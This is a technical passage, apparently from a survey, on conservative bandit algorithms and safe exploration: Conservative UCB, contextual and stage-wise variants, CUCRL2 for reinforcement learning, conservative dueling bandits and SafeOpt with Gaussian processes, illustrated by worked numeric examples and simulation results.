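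The proof for small α shows where the extra regret comes from. Suppose α is 0.002, so the learner may fall behind the baseline by only 0.001 per round, or 10 over the whole run. In one environment, all four alternatives are 0.1 worse than the default arm. In each of four other environments, one of them is 0.1 better instead. To tell these environments apart, the learner has to pull each alternative about 25 times. In the first environment, those 100 pulls lose 0.1 each and use up the entire allowance. A learner that explores less may miss the better arm in the other environments and lose the extra 1,000 it would earn over the run. The theorem's lower bound on regret for this case is 78.

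The upper and lower bounds for Conservative UCB differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can have a much better rate in the worst case. The lower bound holds even if the constraint applies only in the final round. Applying it in every round therefore doesn't worsen the best achievable rate, even though it restricts early exploration.

Yang and colleagues refined both bounds by accounting for the gap Δ0 between the best arm and the default arm. Their penalty is of order KΔ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)), up to logarithms, and their algorithm achieves it without being given the gap. In the example with αμ0 = 0.05, the penalty is about 53 for a gap of 0.1 and about 13 for a gap of 0.01, compared with 80 from the simpler formula. The penalty is smaller when the default arm is nearly optimal because the learner loses little reward by playing that arm to build its budget. The approach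 also covers decision processes with changing states.

### Simulations and excessive caution

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated bandit with five arms. The default arm had a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative had a mean of 0.6, and the other three had means of 0.4. They averaged each result over about 4,000 runs. In one experiment they ran 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1, and in the other they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the number of rounds. In long runs, Conservative UCB's average regret per round came close to that of ordinary UCB. Not knowing the default arm's mean made relatively little difference.

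The experiments also included Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm by Lattimore that favours chosen arms. It had low expected regret, but it explored heavily at the start and broke the constraint in early rounds. It is designed to meet the constraint only in expectation and only at the end of the run, so a company that needs its revenue to pay this month's bills could not rely on it.

In this simulated environment, pulling an arm with a mean of 0.4 reduces the true budget by only 0.05, which one play of the default arm restores. But while the arm's lower bound is 0, Conservative UCB counts the pull as a loss of 0.45 and plays the default arm nine times to cover it.

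Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, measured how much regret this caution adds. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the true budget instead of a lower bound. Its regret was almost the same as unconstrained UCB's, while the real algorithm's was much higher. In their simulation, most of the added regret therefore came from uncertainty about the budget rather than the constraint itself.

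Garcelon and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by bounding the total reward from past exploration directly. Conservative UCB uses a separate lower bound for each arm, so it assumes that all the arms have been overestimated at once. If the learner has pulled four arms equally often, the four separate margins add up to roughly twice the margin for the total. The new check is usually less cautious, although Garcelon and colleagues cannot prove that it always is.

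Their second change applies when the UCB candidate fails the check. Instead of returning to the default arm at once, the learner looks for other arms that pass and pulls the one with the highest upper bound, if that bound is above the default arm's mean. Pulling such an arm can yield information when Conservative UCB would learn nothing. Wu and colleagues had suggested a related change, pulling the arm with the highest lower bound, which they argue helps in practice but improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

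Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm builds on *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which extended the budget check to choices that depend on context. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* presents another variant, which checks the rewards actually received.

### When the baseline's mean is unknown

A company with years of sales data may know the default arm's mean, μ0, quite precisely, but a newer company may not. A higher μ0 raises both what the default plays have earned and what the learner is required to earn. If the learner has played the default arm N times before round t, these effects together contribute (N − (1 − α)t)μ0 to the budget.

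When N is less than (1 − α)t, this expression is negative and the worst case for the learner is a high μ0, so Wu and colleagues use the upper confidence bound on μ0 in the check. When N is at least (1 − α)t, the default plays alone satisfy the constraint, whatever μ0 is. The regret bound for this version has the same form as before, except that one constant rises from 6 to 7.

It matters that the learner combines the two effects before applying the bound. Suppose a candidate earns exactly 0.1 more than the baseline, but the learner knows the baseline's mean only to within 0.2. If it compares the lowest possible value of the candidate with the highest possible value of the baseline, the candidate appears to be up to 0.3 worse, although it is certainly better. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids counting the same uncertainty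 twice by directly bounding the difference between the two. As a result, the learner in Cheng's experiments returned to the baseline much less often.

### A guarantee in expectation

Some companies may only need the constraint to hold on average over possible runs. Wu and colleagues guarantee this by setting the failure probability to 1/n and making α slightly smaller. For 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the failure probability is 0.0001 and the new α is about 0.0999. The learner then keeps slightly more than 90% of the baseline's reward when the confidence bounds are valid, so its average is at least 90% even if, as Wu and colleagues assume, it earns nothing when the bounds fail. The regret bound has the same order as before.

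This argument assumes that no arm has a negative mean. If a failed run could lose an unlimited amount, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure might pull the average below the requirement.

### Rewards that follow no fixed distribution

The results so far assume that each arm's mean stays the same. In the adversarial version of the problem, the default arm has a constant reward, but the rewards of the other arms can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, including one designed to mislead the learner. Past averages are then weak evidence of future rewards, so the learner checks the total reward it has received. It follows a standard adversarial bandit algorithm whenever the constraint would hold even if the next reward were 0, and otherwise plays the default arm. The constraint on received rewards therefore holds with certainty.

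The regret penalty rises from order KL/(αμ0) to order KL²/(αμ0)², where L is again a logarithmic factor. In the example, the factor of 20 becomes 400. With Wu and colleagues' constants for one such algorithm, the penalty is about 90 million for 10,000 rounds and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. No learner can lose more than 10,000 over those rounds, so the bound is informative only for extremely long runs.

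The penalty is larger because the proof counts every round up to the last default play as a complete loss. Default plays can continue until the permitted shortfall, αμ0t, exceeds the regret bound of the underlying algorithm. That bound grows with the square root of t, so the number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/(αμ0)².

Wu and colleagues could not say whether a better algorithm or proof would remove the difference, or whether the adversarial problem is really harder. The question still appears to be open. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) reviews later research on learning with a baseline and lists no result that settles it.

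In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) consider a different constraint. They guarantee that expected regret relative to the baseline is at most 1 over the whole run, while regret relative to the best action grows roughly as √n. Lattimore's result makes this impossible for a baseline that always plays the same arm, so Müller and colleagues assume a baseline that chooses at random and gives every action a positive probability. Following the baseline then also provides information about the alternatives.

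Their algorithm mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm, which starts with a small weight. Whenever the baseline has done clearly worse than the best action, the learner's weight doubles and a new phase begins. According to the learner's estimates, the completed phases gain at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on relative to the baseline, and the current phase can lose at most the next number in the sequence. After four completed phases, the learner has gained at least 15 and can lose at most 16 in the fifth, so its net loss is at most 1.

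Hu and colleagues extend this method to actions with several parts, such as a route made up of road segments. The baseline must use every segment with positive probability, but it doesn't have to use every route. The expected loss relative to the baseline can grow logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the learner doesn't need to know the length of the run. Both guarantees hold only in expectation, and neither applies to a company whose baseline is one fixed website.

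### What the constraint permits and assumes

A large budget permits a long series of bad actions. After 8,000 pulls of the arm with a mean of 0.6, the learner in the example has added 1,200 to its budget, enough for more than 2,600 consecutive rounds with no reward. UCB would not normally choose such actions, but the constraint no longer prevents them. The constraint protects the learner most at the beginning, when the budget is small.

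The constraint does not require the learner to improve. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that a learner can satisfy it while its regret relative to the best policy grows in proportion to αn. Conservative UCB has a separate regret bound that rules this out.

The constraint suits revenue but not irreparable harm, because it lets good rounds offset bad ones. In brain stimulation, 900 comfortable settings would help offset a setting that causes a seizure.

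The guarantee also assumes that the baseline is acceptable. If the current website loses customers, a learner that keeps 90% of its performance will lose them too. Even with a good baseline, an outdated estimate of μ0 can cause a violation. Suppose a company enters a mean of 0.4, but the true mean has risen to 0.5, and the only alternative has a mean of 0.42. The learner settles on the alternative because it looks better than the default arm. It then earns 0.42 per round, less than the required 0.45 (90% of the true baseline), and the budget eventually becomes negative. The version that estimates μ0 from new data would avoid this error.

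The learner also assumes that no arm has a mean below 0, so a single exploratory pull can reduce the budget by at most 0.45 in the example. If an untried arm could have a mean of −10, one pull could reduce the budget by 10.45, and the learner would need 209 default plays to cover it. A learner that wrongly assumed a minimum of 0 would pull the arm after nine default plays, and its budget would fall to −10.

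Finally, the noise must have light tails, meaning that large deviations from the mean are very rare. Wu and colleagues assume that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, the margins are only half as wide as they should be. The algorithm may then overestimate its budget and break the constraint with a probability well above δ.

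## Does the baseline guarantee survive contexts, random rewards and changing states?

As Wu and colleagues expected, later work has extended their approach to contextual bandits, in which the best choice depends on the situation, and to reinforcement learning. The learner still keeps a budget relative to the baseline and explores only while a pessimistic estimate of that budget is at least zero. But the budget becomes harder to estimate, and when actions change the state, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately.

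### Contexts and the confidence ellipsoid

A news site picks an article for each visitor, and the best article depends on who is visiting. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* describes each available action in each round by a vector of d numbers, called features. The expected reward is the inner product of this vector with an unknown weight vector θ. The learner estimates only d weights, even with thousands of articles, so each reward also gives it information about articles it has never shown.

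The algorithm, CLUCB, estimates θ by least squares, with a small penalty λ on large weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence ellipsoid it builds around the estimate contains the true θ in every round. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the learner has a lot of data. The margin of error for an action x is β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where V is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of aaᵀ over the actions a explored so far, and β grows slowly with the number of exploratory rounds.

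Suppose there are two features, λ and β are both 1, and the learner has played the action (1, 0) 99 times and (0, 1) three times. V then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, and the two actions have margins of 0.1 and 0.5. The unplayed action (0.6, 0.8) has a margin of 0.40. In Conservative UCB, by contrast, an untried arm has an infinite upper bound.

In each round, CLUCB selects the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate. It then finds the θ in the ellipsoid that gives the lowest total reward for all exploratory actions so far, including the new one, and adds the known rewards from its baseline rounds. If the sum is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned, it plays the new action. Otherwise it follows the baseline. This check is less cautious than one with separate intervals because it uses the same θ for every action. In the example, the total reward of the 102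 past plays has a margin of 10.0, while the separate margins add up to 11.4.

CLUCB's regret comes from its exploratory rounds and its baseline rounds. In exploratory rounds, it acts exactly like the standard algorithm for linear bandits, whose regret over T rounds is of order d√T log T. Each baseline round adds at most the gap in reward between the baseline and the best action. The number of baseline rounds is bounded independently of T, because the total uncertainty from m exploratory rounds grows like √m, up to logarithmic factors, while the permitted shortfall grows in proportion to m.

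With four features, α = 0.1, δ = 0.001, and a baseline that earns 0.5 when the best action earns 0.6, the proven limit is about 130 million baseline rounds. This assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and that λ and the bounds on the vectors' lengths are also 1. CLUCB did far better than this limit suggests in simulations with 100 actions, four features and the tenth-best action as the baseline. Within 40,000 rounds, its regret per round was approaching that of the unconstrained algorithm. It never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, whereas the unconstrained algorithm often did, especially when α was small.

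CLUCB assumes that the baseline's expected rewards are known. A variant estimates them from data, and its regret grows at the same rate but with a larger constant. Both versions need rewards to be linear in the features. Suppose sport and video each add 0.3 to an article's reward, but the two together add nothing. A learner that has seen many sports articles and many videos, but no sports videos, will predict a gain of 0.6 for a sports video with a narrow confidence interval, and may overestimate how much it can explore without breaking the baseline guarantee.

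### When every round has to meet the requirement

In a clinical trial, each round may be a different patient, and good results for nine patients don't help a tenth who receives a bad treatment. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) therefore requires the expected reward of every action to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's reward in that round. Surpluses from earlier rounds don't count, so an untried arm that might earn nothing is still forbidden after 1,000 baseline rounds. If the arms were unrelated, the learner could never leave the baseline.

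The learner can still explore if rewards are linear and the set of actions is convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed actions is also allowed. It plays a blend of 1 − ρ parts baseline and ρ parts random vector of length 1. If the baseline earns r and the reward parameter θ has length at most S, the blend earns at least (1 − ρ)r − ρS. This meets the requirement of (1 − α)r as long as ρ is at most αr/(r + S). In one simulation, r is 0.5, α is 0.2 and S is 1, so ρ can be 0.067. In the worst direction, the blend then earns 0.467 − 0.067 = 0.4, which is the required amount. This kind of exploration depends on the permitted loss, since ρ would have to be 0 if α were 0.

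Their main algorithm plays such blends until it has enough data in every direction. It then considers only actions whose lowest reward within the ellipsoid meets the requirement. It chooses among these by Thompson sampling, drawing a random θ near the estimate and playing the best action for that θ. The best action overall earns at least as much as the baseline, so it always satisfies the constraint and the algorithm does not permanently exclude it. In the simulation, the expected reward was close to 0.475 at first and stayed above 0.4 throughout the 3,000 rounds shown.

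The regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, and the number of conservative rounds grows only logarithmically with T. An earlier algorithm by Khezeli and Bitar had a bound of order √T on that number. However, Moradipari and colleagues' bound on conservative rounds grows as 1/α⁴, so halving the permitted loss α can multiply the bound by 16. The method also depends on blending actions, which a doctor can do by shifting a dose by 7% but cannot do when choosing between two drugs.

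Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, apply the per-round rule to many related problems at once. They assume that the weight vectors of all tasks lie in a common space of a few dimensions. With 50 tasks, 100 features, two shared dimensions and 10,000 rounds per task, their regret bound is about 1,000, compared with 500,000 for separate learners, ignoring constants and logarithms. But they also assume that the features of the chosen actions are independent draws from a normal distribution, which they acknowledge is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner starts choosing actions by their estimated reward. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the rule to several agents that cooperate to maximize the reward of a whole network.

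### Rewards actually received

The constraints so far concern expected rewards, so a learner can satisfy them and still run out of money through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* requires the rewards actually received to total at least (1 − α)μ0t after every round t, where μ0 is the reward of the default arm, and this guarantee holds with certainty.

This is possible under the assumptions that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the default arm's reward is known and constant, like the interest on a fixed-rate bank deposit. Before exploring, the GenCB algorithm checks whether the constraint would still hold if the next reward were 0. Wu and colleagues used the same check for adversarial rewards. The check needs no confidence bounds, so safety doesn't depend on a failure probability or on any model of the other arms. The default reward may also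 vary within a known interval, but the lower end must be above zero, which excludes cases such as the daily sales of a shop that sometimes sells nothing.

GenCB can be much less cautious than Conservative UCB. Suppose an arm has yielded a total reward of 60 in its first 100 pulls. GenCB counts all 60, while the lower confidence bound in Conservative UCB may still be 0. GenCB constrains the total reward received and Conservative UCB constrains the expected total, and neither constraint implies the other. For example, if the arm's true mean is only 0.3 and the learner was lucky, the received total may be high enough for GenCB's constraint although the expected total is too low for Conservative UCB's.

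GenCB can be built on any standard bandit algorithm. If that algorithm's expected regret over T rounds is at most B(T), GenCB's is at most B(T) + CΔ0, where Δ0 is the gap between the default arm and the best arm and C doesn't depend on T. The part of CLUCB's regret bound that comes from playing conservatively is constant only if the failure probability δ is fixed. With the common choice δ = 1/T, it grows with the logarithm of T.

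For K separate arms, GenCB's conservative part is of order

HΔ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) × [ln(H/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)))]²

where H is the sum of 1/(gap to the best arm) over the inferior alternatives. In the earlier example with four alternatives, H is 15 and the expression is about 11,600, leaving out constants. Always playing the default arm would lose less than that in any run shorter than about 116,000 rounds, so the bound is informative only in longer runs. In the paper's experiments, GenCB had clearly lower regret than earlier conservative algorithms, because it played the default arm less often.

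### What should the comparison be when actions change the state?

In a Markov decision process, an action can do no immediate harm but lead to a state from which good performance is hard to recover. Switching back to the baseline may not help immediately, because the baseline would never have entered that state. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) consider four ways to define the constraint for a process that never restarts.

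One option is to compare policies by their gain, the long-run average reward per step. This can mislead, because the learner may not run a policy for long enough to reach that average. Suppose a policy earns nothing for 100 steps and 1 per step afterwards, while the baseline always earns 0.5 per step. After 100 steps, the learner has earned 0 and the baseline would have earned 50. But the policy's gain is 1, so using gains would count the learner's reward as 100.

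No algorithm can guarantee the most natural condition, that the learner's actual reward never falls below 1 − α times what the baseline would have received, because even the optimal policy can have bad luck. If the learner and the baseline each receive 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently, then in a quarter of runs the learner has 0 after one step when the baseline would have 1. GenCB avoids the problem only because its default arm gives a constant reward. An allowance for chance would have to grow as √t, which would make the constraint looser over time.

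Averaging over all possible runs of the learning algorithm would remove this luck, but the learner sees only one run. It could simulate itself in an estimated model of the environment, but the errors would add up over longer runs.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore fix the sequence of policies the learner has chosen and require its expected total reward from the initial state to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. This resembles the bandit constraint, which sums the mean rewards of the arms pulled. The chosen policies still depend on noisy data, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

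Their algorithm, CUCRL2, builds on UCRL2, a standard optimistic method for reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. From the data so far, it computes confidence bounds on every reward and transition probability, which define a set of plausible models.
2. It selects the policy with the highest gain in any plausible model.
3. It computes this policy's lowest gain over the plausible models and subtracts an allowance for the time before the policy settles into its long-run average.
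4. It adds similar pessimistic estimates for earlier policies and compares the total with the most the baseline could have earned.
5. If the check succeeds, it runs the new policy for a limited number of steps. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

The allowance in step 3 comes from the policy's bias function, which measures how much the starting state affects total reward. Over t steps, the expected total differs from t times the gain by at most the function's span (its highest value minus its lowest). The baseline in their inventory experiment has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651, so its expected total over 100 steps is between about 55.8 and 57.2.

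CUCRL2's regret is of order √T, like UCRL2's, but it may play the baseline for up to order √T steps, whereas CLUCB does so for at most a constant number. Its proof also makes the much stronger assumption that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, while UCRL2 needs only some policy that does. A robot that can stand still violates this assumption, because it never reaches another state if it always stands still. The bound on baseline steps also grows with the longest expected travel time between states under any policy, because a pessimistic estimate has to allow for the slowest plausible recovery. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this dependence.

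In a simulated warehouse with room for six items and random demand, CUCRL2 always satisfied the constraint over 70,000 steps and 100 runs. UCRL2 violated it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

If the process restarts after every episode, most of these difficulties disappear. Each policy has an expected reward per episode, and the constraint applies to the sum of these rewards over episodes, as in a bandit. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with T.

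### A common formula for the price of caution

Yang and colleagues' penalty for separate arms is one case of a formula that also covers linear rewards and processes that restart. Let V0 be the baseline's expected reward per round or episode, and Δ0 its gap to the best policy. If an ordinary algorithm has a regret of C√x after x exploratory rounds, the shortfall that baseline rounds must cover is never more than C²/(4(αV0 + Δ0)), by the same calculation as for BudgetFirst. Up to constants and logarithms, the total regret is therefore at most

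C√T + C²Δ0/(αV0(αV0 + Δ0))

Their lower bound has the same form. Suppose every unconstrained algorithm has a regret of at least ξ√T in some environment. In long enough runs, every conservative algorithm then has a regret of at least order ξ√T or ξ²Δ0/(αV0(αV0 + Δ0)), whichever is larger, in some environment. The settings differ only in the constants:

| Setting | ξ² in the lower bound | C² in the upper bound |
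|---|---|---|
| K separate arms | K | K |
| Linear rewards with d features | d² | d² |
| S states, A actions, episodes of H steps | H³SA | H³SA |
| Episodes of H steps with rewards and transitions linear in d features | d²H³ | d³H⁴ |

The bounds match in the first three rows, so no algorithm can have a much better worst-case rate there. In the last row, they differ by a factor of dH, which is 200 with ten features and 20 steps. Yang and colleagues note that the best rate for this setting was unknown even without a constraint.

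The penalty in the third row contains H³SA, which improves on the S²AH⁵ in Garcelon and colleagues' penalty for episodes. With seven states and ten steps, the new penalty is 700 times smaller. The theorem applies to any algorithm that also provides sufficiently tight lower bounds on the value of its policies.

### Comparisons instead of rewards

In a dueling bandit, the learner never sees a reward. It shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers, feedback that developers also use to fine-tune language models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) assumes that each item has a hidden utility and that the difference between two utilities determines how often one item beats the other. An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so the best item scores 0.5. At every round, the total score of the better item in each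 pair must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total.

CLUCB's safety check doesn't carry over to comparison feedback. Adding 1 to every utility doesn't change the comparison probabilities, so the learner cannot infer the overall level of utility from them. A lower bound on the learner's total utility may therefore stay too low forever. Deb and colleagues construct an environment in which this makes regret grow in proportion to T, even though the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly.

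Their algorithms bound differences in utility instead. If the average utility of a pair is at most 0.2 below the best item's, the better of the two scores at least 0.45, whatever the overall level. When the budget is too small to explore, the algorithms pair the baseline with an informative item so that learning continues, because comparing the baseline with itself would only give a random result. This is safe by definition, because the constraint counts only the better item, but the other item can be very bad.

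Deb and colleagues ran two main simulations, each with 10,000 rounds and 50 random instances. They measured a safety ratio, the learner's total score divided by the baseline's.

| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Items per round | 50 | 40 |
| Features | 10 | 5 |
| Required ratio (1 − α) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest average ratio, unconstrained learner | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds below the requirement, unconstrained learner | about 100 | about 190 |
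| Lowest average ratio, conservative learner | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret of conservative learner relative to unconstrained | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |

Always choosing the baseline gave 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret in the linear case and 2.47 times in the general case. These ratios are averages over the 50 instances, so a single run could still have violated the constraint. Deb and colleagues also tuned the algorithms for low regret. In the linear case, they set the conservative learner's confidence margin to 0.05 times the width the proof requires. They acknowledge that the safety in these experiments is therefore empirical.

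### A nearly constant loss relative to the baseline

All of these constraints allow a shortfall that grows with the length of the run. With a default mean of 0.5 and α = 0.1, it can reach 500 over 10,000 rounds. In Hu and colleagues' method for routes and other actions with several parts, the loss grows logarithmically, to about 9 over the same period, before constants. The learner mixes its own choices with the baseline's. If its estimated regret exceeds a budget, it doubles the budget and restarts with less weight on its own choices. If instead the baseline has done clearly worse than the best fixed action, the learner doubles the weight on its own choices.

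The same algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary sets the losses. If losses follow a fixed distribution and one action is uniquely best, its regret grows only as a power of log T. The result is theoretical, and the algorithm's protection, unlike CLUCB's, holds only in expectation. Hu and colleagues also prove that if the baseline never uses some road segments, an algorithm that keeps its loss relative to the baseline logarithmic may be forced to have regret of order T/log T. Leaving out constants, T/log T is about 1,090 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for √T.

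## How does safe Bayesian optimization enlarge a known safe set?

Safe Bayesian optimization requires every trial to be safe, whether it is a test flight or a stimulation of a patient's spinal cord. The learner tunes numerical settings, such as the gains of a flight controller, and starts with at least one setting known to be safe. Once measurements at that setting show that a neighbouring setting is also safe, the learner adds the neighbour to the safe set and can explore from it.

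### Predicting untried settings

The learner models the unknown function with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite number of settings have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two settings, so it determines how much a measurement at one setting helps predict the value at another. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length-scale ℓ determines how quickly the covariance falls with distance.

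Suppose the learner has measured several settings, and y is the list of results, each with noise of standard deviation σ. If the GP has a mean of 0 before any data arrive, its prediction at setting x has the following mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x):

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured setting, K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured settings, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The standard deviation is small near measured settings and returns to its pre-measurement value far from them.

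The confidence bounds are μ(x) ± βs(x), so a larger β makes them wider. We assume for now that β is valid, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ the bounds contain the true function at every setting and every time.

Take a length-scale of 4 and a noise variance of 1/15, and suppose a first measurement at setting 0 gives 1.6. The formulas then give a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 at that setting. With β = 2, the predictions nearby are:

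| Distance from setting 0 | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.68 | −0.23 | 2.50 |

### SafeOpt step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm most later methods build on. In the paper's problem, the same function f measures both reward and safety. The learner looks for a setting where f is high, but must never try one where f is below a threshold h.

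SafeOpt uses a Lipschitz constant L to certify new settings, as Murali and colleagues do for their Mars rover. It certifies a setting at distance d from a safe setting x if l(x) − Ld ≥ h, where l(x) is the lower bound at x.

Let the threshold be 0 and L = 0.5. The lower bound at setting 0 is 1.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.0, which certifies every setting within distance 2. With β = 4, the lower bound would be 0.5 and would certify only settings within distance 1. If the learner knew that the value at setting 0 was exactly 1.5, it could certify settings up to distance 3.

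In each round, SafeOpt does the following:

1. It computes new confidence bounds and intersects them with all earlier ones. The bounds can therefore only tighten, and no setting ever leaves the safe set.
2. It adds every setting that the lower bound of some safe setting certifies.
3. It finds the potential maximizers. These are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
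4. It finds the potential expanders. A safe setting is a potential expander if its upper bound, taken as its true value, would certify at least one new setting.
5. Among all potential maximizers and expanders, it measures the setting with the widest confidence interval.

Suppose the only available settings are whole numbers. After the first measurement, the safe set consists of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. All five are potential maximizers, because their upper bounds exceed 1.0, the best lower bound. They are also all potential expanders. Even setting 0, which is 3 away from the nearest uncertified setting, has an upper bound of 2.0, and 2.0 − 0.5 × 3 is positive. The intervals are widest at 2 and −2, so SafeOpt measures one of these next. If the measurement at 2 is 1.3, the lower bound there rises from 0.28 to 0.84, which certifies setting 3.

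The safety proof is the usual confidence-bound argument. It holds for whichever certified setting the learner chooses, so later variants could change the selection rule without losing the guarantee. The potential expanders matter for progress because an algorithm that only looks for the best setting within the safe set may never measure a mediocre setting at the edge of that set, even if much better settings lie beyond it.

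### Why a better region can stay out of reach

Because measurements are noisy, the learner can only determine f to within some accuracy ε. From a safe setting x, it can certify a setting at distance d as safe only if f(x) − ε − Ld ≥ h. The reachable set is found by applying this rule repeatedly, starting from the initial safe set, until no new settings are added. Sui and colleagues compare their algorithm with the best setting in this set, rather than with the best safe setting overall.

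A function f with two hills and a valley between them illustrates the difference. The settings run from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.1, the threshold is 0, L is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. On the first hill, f falls steadily from 1.5 at setting 0 to 0 at setting 6. It continues down to −0.5 at setting 8, then rises to 0 at setting 9 and 5.5 at setting 20.

A learner that starts at setting 0 can certify every setting up to 2.8 as safe. From there it can reach 4.2, then 4.9, but the steps get smaller as f approaches the threshold, and the process ends at 5.5. The best setting it can reach is its starting point, with a value of 1.5. The learner never finds the second hill, which is safe from setting 9 onwards and more than three times as high.

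A better selection rule would not help, because the measurements on the first hill are equally consistent with a function that keeps falling all the way to setting 20. Someone who knows a safe setting on the second hill can add it to the initial safe set, and SafeOpt will then explore both hills.

The learner can fail to cross a valley even if every setting in it is safe. To advance by one step of 0.1, it needs the true value of f to be at least 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If the lowest value of f between the hills were 0.1, every setting would be safe, but the learner still could not reach the second hill.

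### The theorem and its time bound

Sui and colleagues' theorem assumes a finite number of settings and an initial safe set that contains at least one setting and no unsafe ones. It also assumes that L is correct, that the noise is bounded, and that f has a bounded RKHS norm, which means that f is not too rough relative to the kernel. With a suitable β, the following two statements then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

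- Every setting that SafeOpt tries has a value of at least h.
- From time t* onwards, the safe setting with the highest lower bound has a value at most ε below the best value in the reachable set.

The time t* is the smallest whole number for which

t*/(β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²

where N is the number of settings that would be reachable with exact measurements, C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²), and β and γ have their values at time t*.

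The information gain γ is the most information that t measurements can give about the function under the GP model. In the example, one measurement gives ½ ln(1 + 15) = 1.39 units of information. Repeating it adds only 0.33, and 100 measurements at the same setting give 3.7 in total. If the values at 100 settings were unrelated, measuring each once would give 139. A smooth kernel makes the values at different settings strongly related, so γ grows slowly and the learner needs fewer measurements. For the squared exponential kernel with d settings to tune, γ grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1).

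The proof divides the run into stages during which the safe set doesn't change. Within a stage, the groups of potential maximizers and expanders can only shrink. SafeOpt always measures the setting in these groups with the widest interval, and the information gain limits how long intervals can stay wide, so all their intervals are narrower than ε after at most about Cβ²γ/ε² measurements. Either the safe set then grows, or it already contains the whole reachable set and the learner knows the best setting to within ε. Each growth adds at least one setting, so there are at most N + 1 stages.

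This bound can be very loose. With 100 reachable settings, ε = 0.1, β = 2 and an information gain of 20, it is about 2.3 million measurements. But measuring each setting 107 times, or 10,700 measurements in all, would narrow every interval to 0.1 even if the learner ignored the relations between settings. The bound is much larger because it allows about 23,000 measurements for each newly certified setting, as if the learner started each stage with no data.

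SafeOpt itself doesn't use ε. A user can choose an accuracy and stop the search when no potential maximizer or expander has an interval wider than that accuracy.

### The first experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which applies the UCB rule to a GP and ignores safety, and Safe-UCB, which applies the same rule but considers only settings certified as safe.

The first test used 100 random functions of two variables, drawn from the GP that the algorithms used as their model. Each function had 2,500 settings, and the algorithms started from 100 different safe settings per function. Over 100 rounds, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely tried a setting below the threshold, while GP-UCB did so repeatedly. SafeOpt found better settings than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes skipped low-value settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum.

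In the second test, the algorithms recommended films using a dataset of ratings by 943 users for 1,682 films. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the overall average. For one user, the algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given five stars. SafeOpt's first four suggestions, including *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, were all safe, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. Across users, SafeOpt still made rare unsafe recommendations, which can happen because real ratings need not follow the fitted model.

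The third test used electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats. The algorithms had to find electrode positions that produced strong muscle activity while avoiding those with a weak response, which are often painful and can set back rehabilitation. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to data from 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. GP-UCB soon violated the threshold, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set. In this test and the film test, SafeOpt had little advantage over the simpler Safe-UCB.

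### Tuning a flying robot

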